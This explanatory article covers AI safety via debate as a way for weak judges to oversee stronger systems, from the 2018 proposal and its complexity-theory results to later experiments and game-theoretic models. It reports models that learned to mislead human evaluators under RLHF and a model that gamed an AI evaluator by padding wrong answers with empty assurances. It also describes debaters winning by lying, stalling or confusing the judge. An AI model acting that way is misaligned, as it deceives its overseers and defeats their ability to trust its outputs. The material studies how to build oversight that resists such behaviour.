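# Does debate between AI systems favour the better action, and when does the honest side win?

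## What is a debate between AI systems, and what counts as the honest side winning?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot easily check. Two systems argue in front of a judge, each for its own answer to a question or its own choice of action. The judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks a winner, and training rewards that system. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI. According to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, it began as a variant of Christiano's scheme for breaking a hard question into easier ones that a model could answer honestly.

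Proponents of debate hope that the debater with the better answer has an advantage, because it can show the answer's merits and meet objections while its opponent has to defend something false. If that is right, systems trained to win will learn to be honest, and a judge could supervise systems that know far more than the judge does. Researchers have not yet settled whether real debaters and judges behave this way.

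### Approval as a reward

Developers shape much of a language model's behaviour with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards outputs that score well. The rules of chess determine the score of a game, but a summary or a piece of advice needs an evaluator to score it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs, and a second model learns to predict their ratings so that training does not need a person at every step. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI model rates the outputs. Both methods reward outputs the evaluator approves of, so they favour better outputs only as long as the evaluator can tell good ones from bad.

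Irving and his co-authors sort tasks by how hard they are for a human to demonstrate or judge. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. A person cannot perform others but can recognise when they go well, such as a robot doing a backflip. In harder tasks still, the behaviour is too complicated to follow, or an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, gives the example of an AI that drafts a contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that the contract does what the client wanted. But if a second AI points to a few lines and explains what is wrong with them, a lawyer can judge those lines quickly.

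Training can raise evaluators' approval of a model's answers without making those answers more correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), RLHF raised human approval by up to 9.4% on question answering and by 14.3% on programming, while correctness barely changed. The evaluators also accepted more wrong outputs than before, often confidently. AI evaluators have the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a training run in which accuracy collapsed towards the end while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to pad wrong solutions with empty assurances that no other conclusion was logical. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, saw a similar pattern when they trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as sole evaluator.

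Researchers could see the gap in the mathematics experiment because they had the correct answers and kept them out of training. Developers with such answers can stop training before accuracy falls. A developer training a system to do open-ended research doesn't have them, and would see only the rising reward.

### The rules of the game

Irving and his co-authors' remedy is to give the evaluator the help of a second system, one with something to gain from exposing flaws. In its simplest form the game has five steps:

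1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

One of their sample questions is whether to interview a job applicant called Eve, given her résumé and links to her past work. Suppose the first debater, customarily called Alice, answers yes, and the second, Bob, answers no because Eve has never managed anyone. Alice replies that Eve led a team of six in her last job and points to the line of the résumé where this appears. If Bob has no reply, the judge can settle the dispute by checking that line, without reading the whole file.

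The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The debaters choose their own positions, so both may back the same answer and neither has to lie, whereas in a school debate or a courtroom somebody has to argue the weaker case. A debater may also answer that the question is too hard to settle. The judge should reward that answer only if the debater can defend it against an opponent who disagrees, because the debate would be useless if a debater could plead ignorance every time.

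In the same game applied to actions, the debaters open by proposing actions instead of answers, then argue about which one to take. A system that acts over time, such as one operating a robot, needs one debate per action, because it can work out each action only after taking the previous one. If an answer is too long for the judge to read, the debaters reveal the parts that matter to their dispute.

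Later researchers have changed the rules. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, Alice writes a solution and Bob argues that it is wrong without offering his own. The judge votes eight times, and if Alice gets six of the votes, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that some methods called "debate" have several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote. These unrelated methods have no judge to persuade, so the arguments for and against debate as a means of oversight do not apply to them.

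### Debate as a source of training signal

Under the 2018 proposal, the systems need to debate only during training, where each verdict serves as a reward. After training, the process can stop after step 2: the system states its answer and no debate follows. The idea is that a system whose answers have had to survive thousands of attacks during training will learn to give answers that would hold up in a debate.

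A model trained through debate might behave worse after its release. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post that accompanied the paper, describes debate as a way to get a training signal for complex goals, and leaves the system's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs to other methods. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) also assume that a system may stop playing its best strategy after release, and their plan keeps training it throughout deployment. A developer could also run a debate when using the system to make an important decision, but the main proposal does not depend on this.

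The usual way to train the debaters is self-play, in which a model improves by playing against copies of itself. Much of its appeal came from the very strong Go and chess programs it had produced shortly before the debate proposal appeared. Because both sides improve together, each always has a useful opponent and they stay equally strong. Equal strength matters because if Alice were much more capable than Bob, she might tell lies that he could not refute.

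People cannot judge every debate in a long training run. Irving and his co-authors suggest training another model to predict the human verdicts, so that most debates need no human judge. They assume that judging a debate takes less ability than taking part in one, so this model could be weaker than the debaters.

### The central claim

The 2018 paper says that the usefulness of debate depends on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The comparison is between two debaters facing the same judge. A debater who gives a false answer must support it with further statements, each of which the other debater can attack. If attacking these statements is easier than supporting them, the false answer loses. The claim also covers false attacks on true answers, because an unfounded objection is a lie that the other debater has to refute.

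Irving and his co-authors wrote that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question, and they did not present it as a theorem. They offered an argument from complexity theory and a small experiment with images as encouraging signs.

Other works word the claim differently. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) states the central assumption as telling the truth being easier than lying. This is a weaker assumption, because a debater may find it easy to tell the truth and still be unable to expose a fluent liar to a judge who is short of time. The same work asks whether the assumption holds for anything beyond easily checked facts, and whether people can judge debaters who are more persuasive than they are. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) adds that some positions may be harder to defend because the case for them is more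 complicated, whether or not they are true. In 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* still listed the central claim as a requirement under study.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

If the central claim holds in some setting, we need the notion of an equilibrium to say what follows about the trained systems. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither player gains by changing only its own. Suppose two ice-cream sellers share a beach where every bather buys from the nearer stall. If both sellers stand in the middle, they are in equilibrium, because a seller who moves to one side loses customers on the other. However, the bathers would walk less if the sellers spread out. The judge in a debate is in the bathers' position, so the rules have to ensure that what suits the players also serves the judge.

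Talk of the honest side winning can mean any of the following:

- (a) An honest debater can win.
- (b) Honesty is the best strategy, so that optimal play is honest.
- (c) Practical training reaches that play.

Claim (a) is that a debater who defends the truth and says only what it believes has a winning line of argument. Theorists split this claim into two properties of a set of rules, completeness and soundness. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines rules as complete if an honest defender of a correct claim can win no matter what the opponent does, and as sound if an honest opponent of an incorrect claim can win, with overwhelming probability, no matter what the defender does.

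Claim (b) is stronger. If interviewing Eve really is the better choice, Alice can win by citing the line in the résumé, but she may also be able to win by inventing a glowing reference that Bob can't check. In that case (a) is true, since honest Alice wins, but her reward doesn't favour winning honestly over winning dishonestly. The 2018 paper states the hope that in every equilibrium of the game both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, which would exclude this case.

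Claim (c) concerns the training process, and it can fail even when (a) and (b) are true. In the board game Hex, for example, a short proof shows that the first player can always force a win, but nobody knows how to do it on large boards. Irving and his co-authors describe how debate training might go wrong if both debaters become honest and, with no lies to rebut, lose the ability to expose them. One debater could then return to lying and win for a while. They also note that no practical system plays optimally, so what matters is how debaters behave near equilibrium. They hope that such debaters would sometimes miss an argument but not try to mislead, and they concede that this is "far from a solid argument".

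Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that theorists have mostly studied debates in which the debaters already know how the judge behaves, and have largely ignored how debaters learn. In the paper's model, the debaters start out not knowing how the judge decides and get one verdict per question. The paper constructs cases in which debaters who oppose each other cannot learn the right answers at all, while debaters who cooperate can learn them with only a constant number of mistakes. These cases show that competitive training won't necessarily find an honest winning strategy just because one exists, though they don't show that ordinary training will fail.

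Buhl and colleagues also separate these steps in sketching how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. The developer would have to show that training had come close to an equilibrium, and that a system at such an equilibrium makes few mistakes. The first step could fail if a model avoids trying certain strong arguments during training, because training would then never reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to guarantee against this.

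### Counting wins

To define the honest side in a way they can apply, most experimenters assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) does this and calls the debater with the correct answer the honest one. Irving and his co-authors recommended assigning sides in experiments partly because human debaters who chose their own might both tell the truth out of habit. But having the correct answer is different from being honest, because a debater can defend a correct answer with claims it does not believe, or sincerely believe a wrong one.

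When the sides are fixed, the honest side's win rate equals the judge's accuracy. Irving and his co-authors observe that if the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the optimal strategy. But an experiment tests the honest debater only against the liars who take part, and a better liar may appear later.

A win rate also needs a baseline. A judge who already knew the answer would get it right without any help, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) records what judges believe before the debate starts. The most common comparison is with consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer with no opponent. Michael and colleagues assign their consultant the wrong answer half the time and regard consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person also has to rate a lone expert who may be unreliable.

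In debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge hears both sides and each side can answer the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the effects of these two differences with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither advocate has seen the other's. If judges do better with debate than with double consultancy, the improvement comes from refutation.

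Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater who wins with the right answer has still chosen which true things to mention, how to frame them and in what order to raise them.

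## Why would the side with the better action be able to win?

If a debater proposes a worse action, its opponent can easily win by proposing a better one. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. If a single system answers "Alaska", the person asking can't tell whether a better destination exists. In a debate, Alice says Alaska, and Bob looks for somewhere the judge would like more. He says Bali, which is warmer, and the judge now prefers his answer.

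Suppose the judge can always tell which of two destinations is better. The debate could then end after two statements. If there is a better destination than Alice's, Bob will name it and win, so Alice has to open with the best one. The judge never has to search through every destination, because Bob has an incentive to do that.

Real options have flaws that a quick comparison misses. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so the judge switches to Alaska. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back to Bali. The judge switches each time because a debater has supplied a fact that the judge lacked.

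The debate ends when one debater resigns because it has nothing left to say that it thinks would change the judge's mind. The judge should not end it as soon as they feel sure, since Bali looked obviously right until Alice mentioned the passport. A debater also may not change its proposal halfway. If Alice had answered Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was enough to show that Alaska was the wrong answer. This rule would be strange for friends planning a trip, but in training it rewards Alice for naming Hawaii at the start.

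In an online discussion with Irving and colleagues about the paper, a reader objected that a strong debater would never have raised the passport, knowing that Bob had a good reply. Irving agreed that the example was overly simple and said he was not satisfied with his own picture of near-optimal debates. If both debaters play perfectly and honesty is the best strategy, they will probably name the same destination and have nothing to argue about. The exchange about the passport shows what Bob could do if Alice opened badly, and this threat gives her a reason to open well.

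### One line of argument for the whole tree

The vacation debate leaves out most of what matters to the choice, such as Bali's beaches, Alaska's summer weather and the time of year. All the possible debates about a question form a tree, in which each statement is a branch and each possible reply is a smaller branch growing from it. If a debater always has ten things it could say, a debate of six statements can go a million ways. The full reason for the right answer lies in the whole tree, but the judge sees only one path through it.

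Seeing one path of arguments can be enough for the judge if both debaters are strong. Alice would use any argument that would win her the debate, so when she leaves an argument out, the judge has some reason to think Bob could have answered it.

Irving and his co-authors compare debate to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on every way the game could continue, and a novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good. But if two copies of AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any person, continue from that move to the end, the novice can count the score. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game can guess which is stronger without understanding their moves.

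*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one path settles the question exactly. Suppose a trip to Bali can go ahead if either of two flights has a seat and either of two hotels has a room. Alice says the trip is impossible. For that to be true, both flights must be full or both hotels must be, so she has to commit to one of these, say the flights. Bob must then name a flight that has a seat, and the judge checks only that flight.

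If the trip is impossible, Alice can pick the pair that is full, and any vacancy Bob claims there won't exist. If the trip is possible, each pair contains a vacancy, so Bob can point to one whichever pair Alice picks. Each extra level of alternatives doubles the number of facts that matter but adds only one choice to the debate. With twenty levels, about a million facts affect the answer, but the judge looks up only one.

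Bob can ignore the hotels in this example because refuting the claim about the flights is enough. Irving and his co-authors want judges to apply the same rule generally, so that a debater wins by exposing a flaw in any one of its opponent's arguments. In competitive debating between people, a team loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered, and an AI debate under that rule would have to follow many branches at once. Human judges may find it unnatural to decide a debate on one flaw, though. If Bob makes a stirring point and a duller one, and Alice shows that the duller one was misleading, the judge may still want to side with Bob.

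The rule also works poorly when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, as practical decisions often do. Irving and his co-authors suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. The reader who objected to the passport argument replied that even if Alice's confidence is right on average, it will be too high for some points and too low for others. Bob can focus on fewer points and attack the one where she was most overconfident. Christiano was relatively optimistic that some mechanism could prevent this cherry-picking, but he didn't work one out.

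### How hard a question can a debate settle?

The 2018 paper makes the argument precise by replacing the human judge with a computer program that has limited time. The paper uses three classes of yes-or-no problems from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them.

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.
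- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A very large Sudoku may be hard to solve, but checking a completed grid is easy.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go under perfect play, if the game has a limit on turns.

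NP includes all of P, and PSPACE includes all of NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P and that PSPACE is larger than NP, though nobody has proved either.

A polynomial-time judge working alone can settle problems in P. If one system hands the judge a proof to check, the judge can settle problems in NP. Now suppose that Alice makes a statement *x* to get the judge to say yes, and Bob makes a reply *y* to get the judge to say no. Alice can be sure of winning exactly when there is a move *x* such that for every reply *y* the judge says yes. In symbols this is ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", *q* is the question and *H* is the judge's program. Longer debates add more of these alternations:

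| Statements | Condition for the answer to be yes | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *H*(*q*) | P |
| 1 | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P, a class that includes NP |
| polynomially many | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) | PSPACE |

Theorem 1 of the paper covers the last row. For any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps solves the problem. The proof is short because a textbook result shows that every PSPACE problem has an alternating formula of this kind. Whoever defends the true answer therefore has a winning move at every turn.

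Lechner and colleagues apply the formula to actions by using a description of the current state of the world as the question and the desired action as the answer. The proposer then has a winning strategy if and only if it proposes the right action. But they doubt that this describes the advantage real AI systems will have over people. No physical machine is likely to solve the hardest problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. When a system such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold seems to do so, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that occur in nature. Irving and colleagues also call their result an analogy and don't expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude from it that a judge's limited time need not, in principle, limit what debate can supervise.

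The judge may not have to read most of the debate. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors count how many bits, or single zeros and ones, the judge must inspect. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. If the calculation has about a million steps, each combining two bits into one, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. They prove that any problem debate can settle efficiently has a protocol in which the judge must inspect only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Their proof, like Theorem 1, assumes all-powerful debaters.

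### Counting primes by halving the dispute

Irving and his co-authors give counting the primes in a very large range as an example of a problem that debate can settle but the judge could not settle alone. In the debate, Alice states a total and then splits it between the two halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until a single number remains, when the judge can easily check whether it is prime.

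Take the numbers from 0 to 15, which include six primes: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

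Alice now has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. She could have included the extra prime in the count for a different half, but Bob would have challenged that half instead. If she had said six at the start, she could have answered every challenge with true counts, and Bob could not have won. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and then test one number. A range of a million numbers would take about twenty halvings.

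The same method can settle a dispute about how a simulation ends, which matters when the merit of an action depends on its consequences. Alice states the result at the end and at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this within that half until they disagree about a single step. But this works only if the simulation involves no chance. Otherwise, a dishonest Alice could choose the random events so that every step is plausible but the final outcome is extremely unlikely. In a simulation with a hundred coin tosses, for example, she could make them all heads. Bob could expose this by pointing to the total number of heads, but Irving and his co-authors do not believe that a revealing measure like this always exists, and they left the problem open.

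### What the argument takes for granted

In Theorem 1, both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime debate, Alice must know the true count for any range Bob picks, and Bob must know which of her counts is false. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that later theorists have designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only limited computing power.

The judge must also be right about the final step. A judge who thought that 15 was prime would have given Alice the win. Irving and his co-authors consider a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice names the lemma where she says the first mistake occurs, Bob defends it, and they narrow the dispute to one small inference. A judge with basic mathematics might be able to check that inference without knowing what its terms mean, but the 2018 paper leaves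 open whether people can do this reliably. People also tend to favour arguments for what they already believe.

Occasional errors by the judge could cause a disproportionate number of mistakes by the debaters. Lechner and her co-authors study debaters who have to learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts. They construct cases where the debaters need to make only *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but *k* wrong verdicts force them to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* times *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, the number of mistakes grows roughly in line with the number of corrupted answers.

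Debaters must be able to explain what is wrong with a bad action in terms the judge can follow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that an AI may have reasons it cannot put into words, such as a statistical pattern learned from a large dataset. Limiting the length of debates also favours actions that are easy to defend briefly. In the online discussion, the reader gave the example of systems that write software. If debaters have no room to argue about whether a program is well designed, they may write programs that score well on speed and size instead. Irving replied that this could equally be a bias towards answers we can be confident of. He thought the important question was whether the bias makes the answers misleading or only less precise.

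Finally, debaters must not be able to fake the evidence they reveal. Two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. Another participant in the online discussion raised a less obvious version of this problem, in which Alice could run a long calculation before the debate and lie about its result, knowing that Bob has no time to repeat it.

### The 2018 experiment with handwritten digits

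When Irving and his co-authors proposed debate, language models were too weak to argue in ordinary language, so the researchers tested the idea with images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters could see the whole digit, while the judge, a small neural network, could see only a few pixels. The debaters' extra information was a substitute for greater intelligence.

One debater claimed the correct digit and the other claimed a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen four or six. They could choose which pixels to show, but could not fake any or show the black background. The judge then decided which claimed digit fitted the pixels better. The researchers had trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels. The debaters were untrained and used a search program that tried 10,000 continuations before each move.

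With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. The corresponding figures for four pixels were 48.2% and 85.2%. OpenAI's post about the work suggests that an image is more likely to contain convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie. In one game, the liar tried to pass off a 5 as a 6 by revealing the curve at the bottom. The honest debater responded by revealing pixels at the top right, where most 6s are blank.

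These results come from games in which the liar had to name one false digit in advance and stick to it. The researchers played out all nine possible lies for each image and counted the image as a loss for the honest side if any lie succeeded. In a second version, the liar did not have to commit to a digit, so it could adapt to whatever the honest debater revealed, and it won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The honest side won only 74.4% of these games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. It won 51.0% of the four-pixel games in which it moved first.

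Even with the commitment, some lies worked well, mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, the judge often accepted a 4 as a 9. Irving and his co-authors thought this was probably because the rules banned showing background pixels. Without the ban, an honest debater could have disproved a claim of 8 by revealing a black spot where an 8 has a stroke.

This was an encouraging first test, but the comparison overstates the benefit of debate, because random pixels are a weak baseline and choosing between two named digits is easier for the judge than choosing among ten. The debaters could also consult the judge while searching for moves, so the experiment did not test whether systems can learn to debate well. A later version, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, adds a comparison with consultancy and trains the judge on the kind of evidence that debaters show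 it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) generalises the pixel game to a model in which every argument reveals one fact about the world.

The OpenAI team also played a similar game among themselves, with people as debaters and judge. The debaters argued in words about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. Irving and his co-authors did not consider the one-pixel limit serious, because if Alice said that a spot was green and Bob knew it wasn't, he could win by revealing that pixel. If he didn't reveal it, he conceded the point. They reported that the honest player tended to win, but the games were informal and they published no win rates.

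### When two actions are hard to compare

The simplest vacation argument assumed that the judge can rank any two destinations. But Bali and Alaska offer such different things that a judge may be unable to say which is better. Alice can then argue that the question has no confident answer. To defeat her, Bob needs to cite an advantage of Bali that she can't counter with an advantage of Alaska that the judge is unable to compare with it. Citing the beaches won't work if she can cite the glaciers, but her claim probably fails if he shows that the traveller can afford Bali and not Alaska.

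A question may also take too long to settle within the debate. Suppose the debaters are arguing about who would win a board game, in a debate limited to 100 moves. Alice says the game will take longer than that. They then play, with Bob trying to win within the limit and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob succeeds, he has shown that they could settle the question. If he doesn't, Alice has shown that the result depends on moves beyond the limit.

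Irving and his co-authors acknowledge that this balance is hard to get right. Researchers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless. They might not notice the opposite failure, in which Alice gives a confident answer she should have withheld and Bob cannot win by pointing this out.

Even when the judge can weigh each consideration for or against an action, someone has to combine them. One debater can summarise all the considerations, and the other can challenge any part of the summary until they are arguing about a single consideration. This works perfectly if the considerations add up, like the costs in a budget. Irving and his co-authors were unsure whether it gives the right result when considerations combine in more complicated ways.

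A judge's preferences might also be circular. A traveller might prefer Bali to Alaska for its warmth, Alaska to Hawaii for its scenery, and Hawaii to Bali for the shorter flight. If Alice has to name a destination first, she loses, because Bob can always name one that the traveller likes better. In *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano proposes treating such preferences as a zero-sum game between two systems that each choose an option. Here, the equilibrium is for each system to pick one of the three places at random, with equal probability. Neither would pick a fourth place that the traveller liked less than all three. Christiano thinks this is good enough for most purposes, because no alternative reliably beats any of the options that remain.

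## Is honesty the best strategy, or only one that can win?

A debater who proposes the better action may be able to win either honestly or dishonestly. If Alice can win the debate about Eve as easily with an invented reference as with the line in the résumé, the game has both an honest and a dishonest equilibrium.

In any two-player zero-sum game, a player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. If a debate game has both honest and dishonest equilibria, reward alone therefore doesn't favour the honest ones. Chance, or how easy each strategy is to learn, would then decide what kind of debater training produces. A developer who wants to rely on the reward needs a game in which every equilibrium is honest.

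### When the most persuasive answer is true

Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey make this requirement precise in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. They divide a debate into two phases. In the answering phase, both debaters see the state of the world, then choose their answers at the same time. In the argumentation phase, they take turns making statements. The judge then runs one test, such as comparing the menus of two restaurants, and divides the reward between the debaters. The answer that earns more becomes the outcome of the debate. The *debate error* is the distance between this outcome and the truth. If the question is where to eat, the error could be how dissatisfied the diner would be with the chosen restaurant.

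Strong debaters can predict how the argument over any pair of answers would end, so they will choose whichever answer does best in that argument, whether or not it is true. Kovařík and Carey call a debate *ε-truth-promoting* if the debate error is at most ε in every possible state of the world and every equilibrium. If ε is zero, optimal debaters always produce a correct answer. The definition covers only the answer, so a debater could still use misleading arguments to reach a correct one.

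To see when debates meet this standard, Kovařík and Carey study a simple kind they call *feature debate*. The world is a list of features, and each turn reveals the value of one. The debaters can't lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge starts with accurate probabilities, updates them correctly on each feature, and ends with an estimate *e* between 0 and 1. The debater whose answer is closer to *e* wins. If Alice answered *a* and Bob answered *b*, Alice's reward is |*e* − *b*| − |*e* − *a*|, and Bob's is the negative of that.

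Suppose a trip needs three connecting flights, and the question is how likely all three are to have a seat. The judge gives each flight an independent 1 in 10 chance of having one. All three do have seats, so the right answer is 1, and both debaters, Alice and Bob, know this. If each debater has three turns, Alice can answer 1 and reveal the seats one at a time, which raises the judge's estimate from 0.001 to 0.01, then to 0.1, and finally to 1. Bob can reveal only irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the planes, so any answer below 1 loses to hers. Kovařík and Carey prove more generally that a feature debate is truth-promoting if each debater has at least as many turns as there are features that affect the answer.

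Now suppose each debater has only two turns. Alice can reveal two seats, and if Bob reveals only irrelevant facts, the judge's estimate stops at 0.1. If Alice answers 1 and Bob answers 0.1, her reward is |0.1 − 0.1| − |0.1 − 1| = −0.9. Both debaters know the trip is possible, but the best answer for each is 0.1. The debate error is 0.9, even though every fact the judge heard was true.

The judge could have avoided this mistake by asking why Bob never named a full flight. One full flight would have won him the debate, so his silence suggests that there wasn't one. But the judge in a feature debate treats the facts presented as though nobody had a motive for choosing them.

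### Confusing the judge and stalling

In the flight example, one side needs more facts than the other. Kovařík and Carey also describe questions that leave the judge confused whichever side is right. Suppose a lamp has five switches and is on if an odd number of them are up. The judge expects switches to be down, but all five are up, so the lamp is on. Each debater has two turns. The judge becomes confident that the lamp is on when it learns that one switch is up, then equally confident that the lamp is off when it learns of a second. The last speaker can therefore win whichever side it is on, by revealing another switch if the judge currently disagrees with it and saying something irrelevant if the judge agrees.

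If the judge instead thinks each switch is as likely to be up as down, its estimate stays at one half until it has heard about all five. Four turns aren't enough for that, so both debaters should answer "one half", which is wrong whether the lamp is on or off.

Choosing the order of speaking at random makes the lamp debate fair to the debaters, but it doesn't make the answer more accurate. Kovařík and Carey suggest measuring how much a debater gains from speaking last. If the gain is large, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. This test would catch the problem in the lamp debate but not in the two-turn flight debate, where the judge's estimate ends at 0.1 whoever speaks last.

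A debater can also stall. Suppose Bob truthfully reveals that the airline running the first flight has gone bankrupt. The judge's estimate falls to zero, and Alice has to use a turn to reveal that another airline has taken over the flight. They have used one turn each, but only Alice needed hers. If she needs three facts to explain why the bankruptcy doesn't matter, it takes her three turns to answer Bob's one statement. He can repeat this with other unlikely problems until the debate ends.

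The results are better for the many practical choices that involve weighing pros and cons. If the pros and cons are independent pieces of evidence, their strengths add up (measured as logarithms of odds). Each debater should then use its strongest points, and the order of speaking makes no difference. The judge's error depends on the points the debaters had no time to mention. Suppose a car has one merit of strength 3, four merits of strength 1 and one defect of strength 4. With one turn each, a judge who started undecided hears 3 in favour and 4 against, and rejects the car. With three turns each, the judge hears 5 in favour and 4 against, and correctly accepts it. Short debates of this kind favour the side whose case rests on a few strong points.

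Kovařík and Carey also consider questions in which each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before. If each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature, the error after each debater has taken *N* turns is at most *L*/2^√*N*, with √*N* rounded down, where *L* limits how much the answer can vary. After 25 turns each, the error is at most *L*/32. The judge can therefore get close to the truth without hearing everything, if the remaining facts are known to be minor.

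### What a listener can learn from the choice of reply

People seem to read meaning into what a debater leaves out. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2000) asked 58 students in Tel Aviv to imagine debating which of two television channels was better. The opponent had cited an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes. The students could reply with a report on Wednesday's or Thursday's programmes, both in their favour, and about 69% thought Wednesday's would be more persuasive. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that a listener who hears about Thursday will suspect that Wednesday's report supports the other side.

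They built a model to test whether such a listener is being irrational. In one version, a traveller wants to go wherever most of five guidebooks recommend, but hasn't read them. Each guidebook is equally likely to recommend Bali or Alaska, so there are 32 possible combinations. Alice always argues for Bali and Bob for Alaska. Alice quotes one guidebook that supports her, then Bob quotes one that supports him, and neither can misquote. A traveller who only counts quotations will almost always hear one on each side and learn very little.

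The traveller does much better by labelling the guidebooks A to E and deciding in advance which replies to accept:

| If Alice quotes guidebook | Bob wins only if he quotes |
|---|---|
| A | B |
| B | C or E |
| C | D |
| D | B or E |
| E | A or D |

Suppose guidebooks B, C and E recommend Bali. Alice quotes B, and Bob would need to reply with C or E. Both recommend Bali, so Alice rightly wins. But if A, C and E recommend Bali, Bob has a good reply to anything she quotes, and the traveller wrongly chooses Alaska. The traveller also chooses wrongly when only A and B or only C and D recommend Bali, but chooses correctly in the other 29 cases. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule for this kind of debate makes fewer than three mistakes.

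In this model, a rival advocate helps only a little. The best rule makes four mistakes if Alice alone may speak and can quote two guidebooks, and five if both debaters speak at the same time, without hearing each other. The gain comes from letting Bob choose his reply after hearing Alice's argument.

The economists also mention a form of debate that never produces the wrong result. Alice lists three guidebooks that she claims support her, without quoting them, and Bob wins only if he can quote one of the three against her. Alice can therefore win only if she really has a majority. The same rule would solve the problem of the three flights. Alice would claim that all three have seats, and Bob would have to name one that doesn't. Kovařík and Carey think such broad claims, which an opponent can later refute, are critical to the success of debate, but feature debate doesn't include them.

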